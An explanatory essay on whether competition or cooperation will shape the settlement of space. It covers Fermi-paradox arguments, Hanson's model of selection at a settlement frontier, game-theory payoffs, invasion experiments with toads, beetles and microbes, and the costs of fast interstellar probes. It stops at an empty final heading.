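# Competition and Cooperation in the Settlement of Space, and Whether Rivalry Is a Reliable Premise

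## What does it mean to say that rivalry will shape the settlement of space?

The settlement of space is the possible spread of people, their descendants or their machines beyond Earth, first to the Moon, the asteroids and the planets, later to other stars and perhaps to other galaxies. No self-sustaining settlement exists yet, so writing about how it will go is mostly theory. Much of this theory relies on a competitive premise, the claim that rivalry, more than agreement or unified control, will determine who settles space and how they use it. *Space governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, describes the usual worry that open space might favour attack over defence or reward the greediest pioneers.

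The argument over this premise began with the question of why no aliens have reached Earth. In 1975 Michael Hart concluded from their absence that no other technological civilisation exists, and Frank Tipler later made a similar case with automated probes. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), both men's figures imply that a single species with ships slower than light could cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought the galaxy might well be inhabited, replied in the early 1980s that civilisations devoted to territory and violence soon destroy themselves once they have apocalyptic weapons. The ones left to settle the galaxy are therefore "those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism" (quoted in Hanson, 1998, *Burning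 the Cosmic Commons*).

Michael Papagiannis, another astronomer, reached a similar conclusion in 1984 through economics. He argued that the distance between stars confines every civilisation to a finite system, and that only those that give up material growth survive its limits. He expected a galaxy full of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (1988), Papagiannis repeated the argument without the ethics. He held that moving resources between stars is unrealistic, so a civilisation that lasts millions of years must keep its use of matter and energy practically flat.

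The economist Hanson replied that selection among settlers could favour the reverse, because the people at an unowned frontier will eventually be those who care most about staying at the front.

### How strong is the case for peaceable settlers?

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, treat settlement as diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water. A population grows until it fills its planet, and a small fraction moves on to the next one. The edge of the settled region advances at roughly √(γD), where γ is the yearly growth rate and D measures how readily people disperse. They assume growth of 0.01% a year, one emigrant per hundred million people per year, and habitable worlds about ten light years apart. The frontier then advances about four light years every million years, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft fly. At that pace the nearest civilisation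 would need about 30 million years to reach Earth. With zero growth, it would need about 13 billion years.

They assume such slow growth because an exponentially growing population always outgrows a sphere whose radius can expand no faster than light. A population growing at 2% a year would overtake even light-speed emigration within about 500 years, so, they argue, every old civilisation must have learned to limit its numbers. This is a good argument against endless population growth but a much weaker one against settlement, because people may send ships for reasons other than crowding. Carroll-Nellenback and his co-authors note that emigration to other stars could hardly relieve overcrowding, and that population pressure probably does not explain most human migrations on Earth either.

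The larger difficulty is that restraint would have to be universal. Jason Wright, one of those co-authors, had earlier named the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of supposing that every settlement of every species will lose interest in expansion and never regain it. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) contains the bluntest version of the objection: "it only takes one bad actor to ruin the equilibrium". Sagan and Newman anticipated this, writing that the peaceable adaptation must hold, with very high precision, for every state and every individual. Newman and Sagan mention one thing that could make it hold so widely, a very old civilisation that imposes "an absolutely stringent galactic hegemony" and forbids the settlement of inhabited planets. Their reply to Tipler, according to the 2018 paper, was that intelligent species would restrain themselves and try to destroy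 any life that did not. Both suggestions replace the good character assumed in the original argument with enforcement.

Papagiannis's argument has lasted longer. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum revived it in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), arguing that exponential expansion may be unsustainable for anyone and citing the Kung San of the Kalahari as proof that slow-growing societies can endure. A critic replied in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) that the Kung San do not dominate the world because they did not colonise it. A slow-growing society can therefore last without spreading far, whereas Western civilisation has spread over much of the planet, even though it may yet collapse.

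### Competition, war, selection and control

Much of this dispute is hard to follow because "rivalry" covers several different things. Competition here means that several actors seek the same limited prize. It includes war, which is competition by force, as well as peaceful contests, such as two companies racing to the same ice deposit on the Moon.

A selection effect doesn't require deliberate competition. A trait becomes common because its bearers spread or survive more, whether or not anyone chose it, and even if the bearers have never heard of one another. Sagan and Newman argue from selection, as Hanson does, but they think it acts before departure, by removing aggressive species that don't survive their own weapons. Hanson thinks it acts among the settlers and favors speed. Both could be right about the same species, because a fast settler who lands only on empty worlds need not be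 aggressive.

Cooperation means that separate actors restrain themselves or act jointly because each gains by it. If they instead submit to one ruler, that is unified control. Its purest form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy. Newman and Sagan's galactic hegemony would be an example.

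Competition and cooperation can occur together, because groups cooperate internally in order to compete externally. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, gives the standard examples of cells that work together in a body and people who work together in a state. Bodies still eat each other and states still fight. Tomasik finds a long trend towards larger cooperating units in both biology and history, but this trend is not by itself evidence against rivalry in space, since the last two blocs could be the most dangerous rivals. If the trend ends in one bloc, the result is neither competition nor cooperation. Bostrom, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks it "more likely true than not" that Earth-based life will end up as a singleton. Rivalry might well produce the winner, but afterwards the winner's wishes would decide what happens to the stars. The competitive premise therefore depends heavily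 on whether one bloc wins before or after the ships leave.

### Distances and machines

Nothing travels faster than light, and Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away. A question and its answer would take about eight and a half years, and a ship at a tenth of light speed would take 42 years one way. Stars in our neighbourhood are sparse, with about ten within ten light years at the density Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use (0.0023 per cubic light year). The speed of light also limits growth. *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) projects that energy use growing at 1% a year would reach the full output of a star in 3,000 years and of a galaxy in 5,000. The galaxy figure is almost certainly wrong, because parts of the galaxy are tens of thousands of light years away.

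Most recent arguments assume that machines go first. A self-replicating probe is an automated spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what a very ambitious programme of such probes would need. Their self-replicating payload weighs 30 grams, and they consider three launch speeds, each with a different rocket for braking: 50% of the speed of light with fission (35 tonnes in all), 80% with fusion and 99% with antimatter. The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's light would be enough to begin settling every galaxy within reach.

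The six-hour figure depends heavily on the 30 grams, which is a guess by analogy with acorns and bacteria. Armstrong and Sandberg also give a conservative upper bound of 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas. If everything else scaled in proportion, six hours of sunlight would become roughly 11,000 years. That difference would matter greatly to anyone planning the project, though 11,000 years is still short on the timescale of a galaxy.

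A galaxy is "within reach" if a craft leaving now could eventually get there. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, galaxies beyond about 16 billion light years are already too far away. The region inside that limit is the reachable universe, and it loses galaxies all the time. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* draws the related conclusion that even the observable part of such a universe shrinks. The steady loss of reachable galaxies would give even a settler with no rivals some reason to hurry.

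These distances create three different settings for rivalry. Inside the solar system, signals take minutes or hours, and rivals can bargain, inspect and retaliate much as they do on Earth. Across the galaxy, every settlement acts on news that is years or millennia old. Beyond the galaxy, the delays run to millions of years, and rivals' only contact may be a shared border. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models two civilisations that both expand as fast as they can and asks where their domains touch. He finds that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation would imply some limit on the observer's own future growth, which makes the two competitors even if they never fight.

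What happens in one arena can affect the others. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a single burst of self-replicating probes settles most of the places anyone will ever settle. In that scenario, rivalry or agreement in the solar system when the probes launch could determine the outcome everywhere else.

### Two games

Arguments for the premise often use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Suppose two factions, A and B, could divide the nearby stars between them. Each can restrain itself and keep to its share, or grab whatever it can reach. They choose once, at the same time, and nobody can enforce a promise. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

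| | B restrains | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A does better by grabbing (5 against 3). If B grabs, A still does better by grabbing (1 against 0). Let p be the probability that B restrains. Grabbing is worth 1 + 4p to A and restraint is worth 3p, so grabbing is better by 1 + p, whatever A believes about B. B reasons the same way, so both grab and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Trust does not help, because the surer A is that B will restrain, the more A gains by breaking the deal.

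The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Here, joint restraint brings a larger prize than any faction could get by seizing what it can.

| | B restrains | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A grabs | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, restraint is now worth 5p to A and grabbing is worth 3, so A does better by showing restraint when p is above 60%. Mutual restraint and mutual grabbing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one occurs depends on what each faction expects the other to do, and the payoffs alone do not settle that. A race can therefore start between factions that would both have preferred peace.

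Whether space resembles the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt depends mostly on whether an actor gains more from grabbing while the other side holds back than from mutual restraint. Claiming an empty star system that the first arrival keeps for a billion years looks like the prisoner's dilemma. A fight in Earth orbit, where the wreckage would threaten both sides' satellites, looks more like the stag hunt. The actors' aims also matter, since a faction that can do everything it wants with a hundred stars gains little from the next hundred. Citing the prisoner's dilemma as proof of rivalry assumes the payoffs that need proving. It also assumes a single round, though players who reciprocate can do well when the game repeats.

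### What the premise needs

No author in this literature lists everything the competitive premise requires, although Hanson is unusually open about his own assumptions. In the strongest version of the premise, rivalry decides who gets space and also removes much of what people care about from the future. This version seems to require six conditions.

1. Several independent actors. They may be states, firms, alien civilisations or machines (Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, expects any advanced aliens we meet to be artificial), but no single agency can control them all.
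2. First-come ownership. Whoever arrives first gets the site, so that delay costs territory.
3. Unenforceable agreements. The actors cannot bind one another to a division of space, or cannot detect and punish those who break it.
4. Insecure holdings. Others can take or destroy what a settler has, so settlers must go on spending on strength after they arrive.
5. Room for selection. Settlers differ, pass their traits on to the settlements they found, and do so for enough generations that the fast or the strong come to predominate.
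6. A price in other values. Speed or strength costs something worth having, such as leisure, kindness or resources that could have lasted. If it costs nothing, rivalry changes the names on the map and little else.

The second and fourth conditions are in tension, because the easier it is for latecomers to evict the first arrival, the less arriving first is worth and the greater the need to arm. The strongest form of the premise therefore requires a head start that helps the first arrival but does not make it safe from eviction.

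Weaker versions of the claim require fewer conditions. A wasteful race to the stars requires only the first three and some loss from hurrying. War requires several actors, failed agreements and insecure holdings, but it can happen without any selection among settlers. Hanson's argument does not require insecure holdings, because he assumes that each site goes to whoever lands first and sets aside differences in how hard sites are to defend. Showing that interstellar war is impractical would therefore not refute his conclusion. A way to enforce claims on empty stars would undermine it, even if settlers remained just as ambitious.

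## Does selection at a frontier favour the fastest settlers?

Hanson's argument holds even if most settlers don't care about speed, as long as some travel faster than others and have descendants who do the same. He worked out the consequences in 1998 in a model of oases and seeds. An oasis is a place with concentrated resources, such as a star, and a seed is whatever a colony launches to settle another oasis. A seed that lands builds an economy and eventually uses it up launching a batch of new seeds, most of which fail on the way.

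Hanson gives each oasis to the first seed to land, because he cannot see how anyone would enforce a claim to an empty star against seeds flying at a substantial fraction of light speed. He also assumes that settlers' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion runs for a long time before it meets another. He assumes, too, that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone. Under these assumptions, after enough generations, the settlers at the front will be those with the highest average speed that a lineage can sustain. Slower settlers may be more numerous and happier, but they will be behind the front.

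### The arithmetic of the leading edge

Follow one colony for a generation, from the landing of its founding seed to the landing of the seeds it sends out. Call the distance between the two landings x, the time between them T, and the speed of the ships v. The flight takes x/v, so the colony has T − x/v in which to grow before launch. Hanson defines growth per generation as

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

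Here R is the resources available to the colony at the end of its stay, excluding those used for the launching site. C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. G is therefore the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, as long as free oases remain.

Suppose that a colony starts with the resources for one seed, doubles them every 10 years, and can choose only when to launch its seeds. Each hop covers 20 light years at half the speed of light, so it takes 40 years, and one seed in 64 survives.

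| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Expected survivors (G) | Years per hop | Speed of the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 0.5 | 90 | 0.222c |
| 60 | 64 | 1 | 100 | 0.2c |
| 80 | 256 | 4 | 120 | 0.167c |

Settlers who leave after 50 years advance fastest, but each generation is half the size of the one before, so the lineage dies out. Settlers who leave after 60 years just replace themselves. Settlers who wait 80 years found four new colonies instead of one, but they advance more slowly. After 10,000 years the 60-year settlers are 2,000 light years out. The 80-year settlers reach that distance 2,000 years later, when the good sites are already taken.

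The same reasoning holds for other numbers. If settlers at the front could still multiply (G above 1), some could leave a little earlier, found fewer colonies and pull ahead. This stops being possible only when G falls to 1, so a stable leading edge has the largest x/T at which a colony can still replace itself. Hanson gets the same result when settlers can also adjust the length of the hop and the speed and toughness of the ship.

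"Fastest" is a slightly misleading word for these settlers, because they spend most of each generation in the example building. Ships that travelled at almost the speed of light, with the same price and losses (a generous assumption), would shorten the generation from 100 years to about 80 and raise the front's speed to 0.25c. An economy that doubled every five years instead of every ten would shorten it to 70 years and raise the front's speed to about 0.29c. In this example, at least, doubling the rate of economic growth speeds up the front more than doubling the ships' speed does.

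The model also implies that, on average, only one of the seeds a leading colony launches survives to found another colony, whether it launches 64 or a trillion. Tougher seeds are therefore very valuable. If better shielding halves the risk per light year, the number of seeds needed for one survivor falls to its square root, from 64 to 8 in the example, so a colony should be willing to spend up to eight times as many resources on each seed. This multiple grows quickly as losses increase. Hanson calculates that a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion plain ones.

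Contrary to the usual picture of an early rush, Hanson concludes that people who wanted their descendants at the front would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth, which had sped up over history, began to slow. With steady doubling and a steady risk per light year, hops of 10 light years advance the frontier at the same 0.2c as hops of 20, because a colony making the shorter hop needs only eight seeds, builds for 30 years and flies for 20. Any fixed delay on landing then makes the longer hop better, so settlers should keep building and aim farther until their growth begins to slow.

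### What happens behind the front

Few lineages stay in the lead for long. Some seeds land late or miss, and a colony that loses a few decades finds some of the stars ahead of it already taken. In Hanson's analysis, settlers who have fallen behind but still want their descendants as far forward as possible would stay longer at each oasis to send more seeds, spend more on finding out which sites were still free, and accept kinds of site that the leaders had passed over. This takes time, so each generation on average falls further behind, although it is also larger than the last.

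Settlers avoid sites where a colony would grow too slowly to catch up with others. Poor sites therefore stay empty, and nobody begins a huge, slow project such as collecting most of a star's light. This leaves a quiet region where the resources that can be used quickly are gone and the slower ones are untouched, which Hanson compares to a forest after a wildfire.

He points out that we could be living in one. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that local matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light, and an old wave of alien settlers could have left them that way. If so, there should be a wall of fresh activity somewhere in the distance and a local shortage of whatever supports fast growth. As of 1998, astronomers had neither seen these signs nor ruled them out.

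The quiet region seems to be the weakest part of the model. Slower settlers with different preferences could follow the first wave and use what it left, and Hanson says that neglecting such waves is perhaps his most serious omission. He replies that a second wave with less than 79% of the first one's speed would have covered less than half the volume (0.79³ is about 0.49). This is true at any given moment, but the second wave keeps moving. Within a single galaxy, it would eventually reach almost everywhere, so the region would not stay quiet.

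### The crucial era

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life in a million years' time, Hanson himself largely concedes that the region behind the frontier would be quiet. When a colony sends out its seeds, it can leave a few settlers behind with almost no effect on its place in the race. Those settlers can develop their own oasis and then repopulate abandoned ones nearby. They could keep what they had, because invading a developed oasis would use more resources than it gained. Selection against staying put is also weak, so their aims could be almost anything.

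Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the front, so selection could determine who arrives first at nearly every star and still have little effect on how anyone uses those stars afterwards. This seriously limits the competitive premise.

Hanson also argues in the chapter that whether the race happens, and so whether evolutionary analysis applies at all, depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, people there can punish anyone who leaves without permission, because later ships will be better and more numerous. Once growth slows, this advantage fades. If enough settlers with different aims then get far enough ahead, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them effectively, so the race can no longer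 be stopped.

Suppose the front is 100 light years ahead, moving at 0.2c, and the authorities at home send a ship straight after it at 0.5c. The ship would have to travel 167 light years to catch up, and with the same risk per light year as before, only about one ship in a quadrillion would survive the chase. Pursuers who stopped to build on the way would move no faster than the settlers they were pursuing.

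Preventing the race would therefore require extensive coordination from the start. In Hanson's extreme case, a stable central government ensures for a million years that all settlers have nearly the same personality and work to prevent deviation in their neighbours, descendants and future selves. If those settlers wanted slow settlement, settlement would be slow. It is unclear how much less coordination would be enough, but an agreement that failed once, in one direction of expansion, might be too weak.

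Hanson makes a modest claim for his scenario, giving at least a 5% chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Some of these assumptions could easily fail. He assumes that neighbouring oases gain little from joint development, but concedes that on Earth economies of scale have let people far behind a frontier compete well with people on it. He also assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan violates that assumption by sending probes from the Sun straight to other galaxies, so selection would have only a few generations to act. By contrast, hops of 20 light years would take about 5,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide.

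His argument requires little variation among the first settlers. If even one or two of them want to win at any cost, enough generations of competition should bring their descendants to the front. Error-corrected copying could prevent new variants from arising later, and a finite reachable universe would eventually end the race, but neither would remove the ambitious settlers who left at the beginning.

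### Toads in Australia

Nobody can test whether an interstellar frontier favours the fastest settlers, but biologists have tested the mechanism in living populations. The best-known case is the cane toad, which Australians released in 1935 to control insects in sugar-cane fields. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the toads' advance across the tropical north has sped up from about 15 to 60 km a year. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) links the acceleration to longer legs among toads at the invasion front.

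Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, report that the daily movement of toads at the front rose three- to tenfold. They call the mechanism spatial sorting. Toads that move far end up together at the edge, so they breed with each other. Their offspring are faster on average, and the fastest of those move on and breed in turn. They compare this to a race between rowing boats with random crews. If the organisers occasionally stop the race and shuffle rowers between nearby boats, the best rowers gradually collect in the leading boats.

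Unlike ordinary natural selection, spatial sorting favours fast movers even if speed doesn't help them survive or reproduce. To show this, Shine and colleagues simulated organisms whose movement genes had no effect on their number of offspring. They found no net selection for movement in a sample taken after 500 generations from a population that filled a fixed space, but in an expanding population, genes for high mobility were common at the front after 100 generations.

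Speed may even harm the toads. The traits that help them travel also cause spinal injuries, and highly mobile toads die more often. Researchers took this as a hint that sorting outweighs ordinary selection in the toads, but they lacked the data on lifetime reproduction to settle the matter.

The toads fit Hanson's model well but not perfectly. In both cases, fast movers fill the front because slower ones have not reached it, and a lineage can lose welfare or fertility and keep its lead as long as it still replaces itself. But the toads get faster than any of their ancestors partly because sex combines the stamina of one parent with the straight path of another. Colonies of machines would need an equivalent, such as copying designs from successful neighbours, or a supply of new variants. Without either, sorting would only bring the fastest original lineage to the front.

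Selection also needs differences that parents pass on. Differences in movement may not be inherited, since even genetically identical cells can separate into movers and stayers, as *Tracking Cell Movement in Two‐Dimensional, Fragmented Microcosms Reveals Dispersal Syndromes and Strategies* reports for a single-celled pond organism. The evidence of inheritance in the toads is fairly strong. *The accelerating anuran* describes differences in hopping between front and core populations that persisted in animals raised in captivity under standard conditions. A University of Waikato summary of later work by Brown, Phillips and Shine adds that the offspring of front toads, much like their parents, walk in straighter lines than the offspring of toads from older populations.

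The simple account of long legs has held up less well. *It is lonely at the front* reports that relative leg length first fell as the toads crossed Australia and rose again only near the vanguard. In *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) found that front toads have more endurance than toads from a long-settled area but are no faster. This result fits Hanson's model fairly well, since a front advances at the average speed over a whole generation, including stops. Settlers who travelled quickly between stars but then stopped for centuries would therefore do badly.

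### Replays with beetles and bacteria

The toads invaded Australia once, so chance might explain part of what they did, but researchers can repeat an invasion many times in the laboratory. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* reports such an experiment with beetles. Some populations sorted themselves as they spread, while the experimenters shuffled others so that fast movers could not accumulate at the edge. After 10 generations the sorted populations had spread 8.9% farther on average.

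Evolution at the front raised the average speed modestly, but made the speed of individual invasions much less predictable. The variance in speed between replicates was 41.4 times larger among the sorted populations, which included the two slowest in the experiment. A model of what selection favours after very many generations is therefore a poor forecast for the first few waves out of the solar system. It should do better for a long expansion on a broad front, where fast sectors can overtake slow neighbours.

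*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* reports a similar beetle experiment that ran for eight generations. Beetles from the edge dispersed more than beetles from the core but had lower intrinsic growth rates, perhaps because moving uses energy that would otherwise go into offspring. The experimenters had expected higher growth rates at the edge, since fertile beetles should colonise more. The result resembles that of the 60-year settlers, who beat a lineage four times as fertile, though the cause may be different.

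Selection does not always favour faster spread, even in an expanding population. In *An evolutionary stable strategy to colonize spatially extended habitats*, Liu, Cremer and colleagues (2019) put bacteria in the middle of an agar plate and gave them 24 hours to fill it. They then took a sample at a fixed distance from the centre and used it to start the next plate. They did this for 50 rounds, or about 600 generations, at each of five distances. Bacteria sampled far from the centre evolved to spread faster, while those sampled near it evolved to spread more slowly. At 15 mm, their speed stayed close to their ancestors' 6 mm an hour.

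When Liu and colleagues mixed two strains on one plate, the slower strain dominated the interior and the faster one dominated the outer region. Grown alone, the faster strain was more abundant everywhere, so it was weak near the centre only when it had a slower competitor. From a model, they derived the rule that the speed no mutant can beat at distance X from the origin is X multiplied by the growth rate. Under this rule, the best speed depends on the size of the territory.

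The rule may not apply to stars, because many bacteria share each spot on a plate, whereas in Hanson's model the first settler to arrive takes a whole oasis. But his settlers who stay put lead to a similar division of territory. The earlier they stop, the more abandoned oases they can claim. Fast settlers would hold the rim of the expanding region, while others held much of the interior.

### Yeast that cooperate

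If selection at a front favours speed, and groups that cooperate grow faster, then it could also favour cooperation. Two teams tested this in 2013 with yeast, which digests sucrose outside the cell with an enzyme called invertase. Most of the resulting sugar drifts away, and any nearby cell can eat it. A cell that makes no invertase saves the resources needed to make it and eats the sugar its neighbours release. Biologists call the producers cooperators and the non-producers defectors.

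Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, set out to make this a real prisoner's dilemma. They created defectors by deleting the invertase gene in one strain, and made that strain resistant to a drug that slows growth. Adding more of the drug slowed only the cooperators, which increased the disadvantage of cooperating. They also chose a food on which defectors could grow alone, though more slowly, so that cooperators would not be the only ones able to settle empty territory.

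In shaken liquid, where all the cells mix, cooperators declined from every starting frequency once the drug put them at a disadvantage. On agar, where a colony can expand, they declined at first and then increased. They increased over a range of disadvantages, even from a starting share of only 1%. Pictures of the colonies show why. Few cells founded each new patch at the edge, so by chance some patches contained only cooperators and others only defectors, and the colony split into wedges. Cooperator wedges grew faster, widened and displaced their neighbours. As a control, the team repeated the experiment on glucose, which yeast can eat without invertase. Cooperation then brought a disadvantage and no benefit, and cooperators declined from a starting share of 90%.

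The arithmetic uses the same kind of formula as Newman and Sagan's diffusion model. Let c be the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the group, both as fractions of the basic growth rate W, and let D measure dispersal. The speeds are then:

- a front of defectors advances at 2√(DW)
- a front of cooperators advances at 2√(DW(1 + b − c))
- defectors invade cooperators' territory from behind at 2√(DWc)

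With the values that Van Dyken and colleagues used in their simulations (b = 0.5, c = 0.1), the cooperators' front moves about 18% faster than a defectors' front and almost four times as fast as the defectors chasing it. The defectors therefore fall further behind the front, even though they outcompete cooperators wherever the two meet. More generally, cooperators at the front outrun the defectors behind them as long as (1 + b)/2 is greater than c.

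That condition can hold even if b is negative. A lineage that harms everyone around it can keep the lead once luck has put it there, because nobody behind can catch up. Competition from neighbouring groups along the front stops it. In simulations of a front one patch wide, cooperators did no better than chance, and often worse. They gained only on wider fronts, where fast-growing groups could overtake slow ones next to them.

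In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) independently found that cooperators become more common at the front of an expanding yeast population and can outrun an invading wave of defectors. In *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions*, Korolev (2013) gave a theory in which a mixed wave splits into pure cooperators in front and defectors behind.

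Researchers dispute how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains and found that all of them produced invertase, so defectors may be mostly a laboratory creation. A later critique, *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, questions whether invertase production counts as cooperation, since producers keep about 1% of the sugar for themselves, which gives them a substantial advantage when they are rare and sucrose is their only food. This objection is weaker against Van Dyken's experiment, where the defectors had other food and the cooperators declined in liquid even when rare.

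*The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2024), by Luo, Lu and colleagues, presents a more serious challenge. The bacteria it describes swarm across a surface by jointly producing a slippery substance. Cheaters invaded the population over repeated rounds of expansion on solid plates but not in well-mixed liquid, the reverse of the yeast result. This is probably because these bacteria have to cooperate to spread at all, so spreading gives cheaters something to exploit.

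Earlier work on the same species had suggested that expansion is not enough. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier, 2013) found that selection can favour costly swarming because it expands the population, but that bacteria that always cooperate need close relatives around them. Bacteria that cooperate only under certain conditions do well more reliably.

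How far the benefit spreads also matters, because cooperators gain no lead from a benefit that goes to everyone. In *Spatial segregation and cooperation in radially expanding microbial colonies under antibiotic stress*, drug-resistant cells protected sensitive ones across the whole colony, and the sensitive cells shared the expanding front.

### Would cooperative settlers hold the front?

Hanson described something like the yeast wedges five years before the experiments. He suggested that a very intense race might select for "threads", groups of related colonies that work together from the interior to the front. Members of a thread would exclude outsiders and predators, and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. They would waste seeds on rivals only along the thread's outer surface, and the better threads would slowly take over more of the front.

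This works only if relatives stay close together. Van Dyken and colleagues warn that their result does not apply to organisms that disperse over very long distances, because long jumps mix the wedges. Hanson's seeds jump much farther than the spacing between stars. At the density of stars near the Sun, a colony that sends seeds 20 light years has roughly 80 star systems within range, and non-relatives may hold many of them.

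On the other hand, seeds at the front all fly in nearly the same direction, so there is little of the sideways movement that breaks up a wedge. Threads could plausibly survive if each group aimed its seeds carefully, though Hanson only sketches this idea and does not model it. Unlike yeast, settlers could also refuse help to colonies that do not return it. Over such distances, help and refusals would both take decades to arrive.

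Frontier selection therefore probably favours speed, provided that settlers differ, pass on their habits and compete over many generations. It sometimes also favours cooperation among neighbours, when cooperation speeds them up and they can keep most of the benefit. The successful yeast cooperators grew faster than the defectors and took their territory. The mutual restraint that Sagan and Newman expected is different, because a group of settlers who cooperated by leaving stars alone would be slower than a group who cooperated by building more seeds, and would fall behind as the 80-year settlers did.

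## How much would a race for the stars waste, and which values would lose it?

Settlers who want more than territory can avoid falling behind by racing first and building later. Carl Shulman, who writes about humanity's long-run future, made this argument in 2012. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a 2023 post about which values are likely to spread through space, presents it as a better reason to doubt that greedy values will win than the hope that advanced civilisations will all discover the same moral truth.

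Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. A Eudaimonian probe can do whatever a Locust probe does until it reaches the farthest galaxies, and start building only then. This requires an extra instruction, which might add a billionth to the vast stores of technical and astronomical data that any such probe already carries, and data is a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that the instruction would slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light year behind, far less than either side would gain or lose by chance from the spacing of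 stars.

The trillionth is only a guess, but the argument can hold even if the slowdown is much larger. A slowdown of one part in a million would leave the Eudaimonians 10,000 light years behind over the same distance, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy. But a slowdown of 1% would leave them 100 million light years behind, and they would lose a great many galaxies.

In an endless universe, any slowdown would be fatal because faster probes would eventually surround slower ones. But the reachable universe is only billions of light years deep, so expansion would end before selection could eliminate every slower probe. Shulman also expected error-corrected copying to make mutations very rare. As the universe fills up, burning resources for speed gains less, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they settled.

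Hanson agreed in a comment, with conditions. Patient settlers would have to control a large share of the first wave, compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it had fallen too far behind the front to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems right about the probe, but the people who launch it would still have to want to include that instruction, and another commenter pointed out that they gain nothing by doing so.

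### What speed costs

Shulman's Eudaimonians also burn resources to go faster, as long as they gain more than they use. How much they would burn depends on the resources needed for each increase in speed, which Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* for a civilisation that can convert mass into energy perfectly.

Suppose the civilisation makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them. The Lorentz factor, γ, is a moving object's total energy divided by its energy at rest. All the energy in the original mass ends up in the probes, which contain a fraction f of that mass, so γ = 1/f. Their speed is then c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light.

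| Share of mass made into probes (f) | Lorentz factor (γ) | Speed | Years to travel 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.44c | 229,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.87c | 115,000 |
| 27% | 3.7 | 0.96c | 104,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.995c | 100,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99995c | 100,005 |

The first gains in speed take few resources, and the last ones bring almost no benefit. A civilisation that cuts f from 10% to 1% gives up nine in ten of its probes so that the rest arrive about 500 years earlier on a journey of 100,000 years.

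Sandberg gets the 27% from a plan to reach every point in a sphere at the same moment, with slow probes for the nearby targets and probes at almost light speed for the edge. (He seems to have dropped a factor of two. His formula gives about 42%, which would mean 0.91c, but this makes little difference to the rest of the argument.)

A probe also needs fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light, a probe travelling at 0.87c must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and one at 0.995c with about 20 times. Fusion and fission rockets need far more. At 0.87c, interstellar gas also hits each square metre of the probe's front with about 46 kilowatts of radiation, and a collision with a dust grain causes an explosion. Heavier shielding helps, but at some point extra resources add almost no speed.

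### A race in plain view

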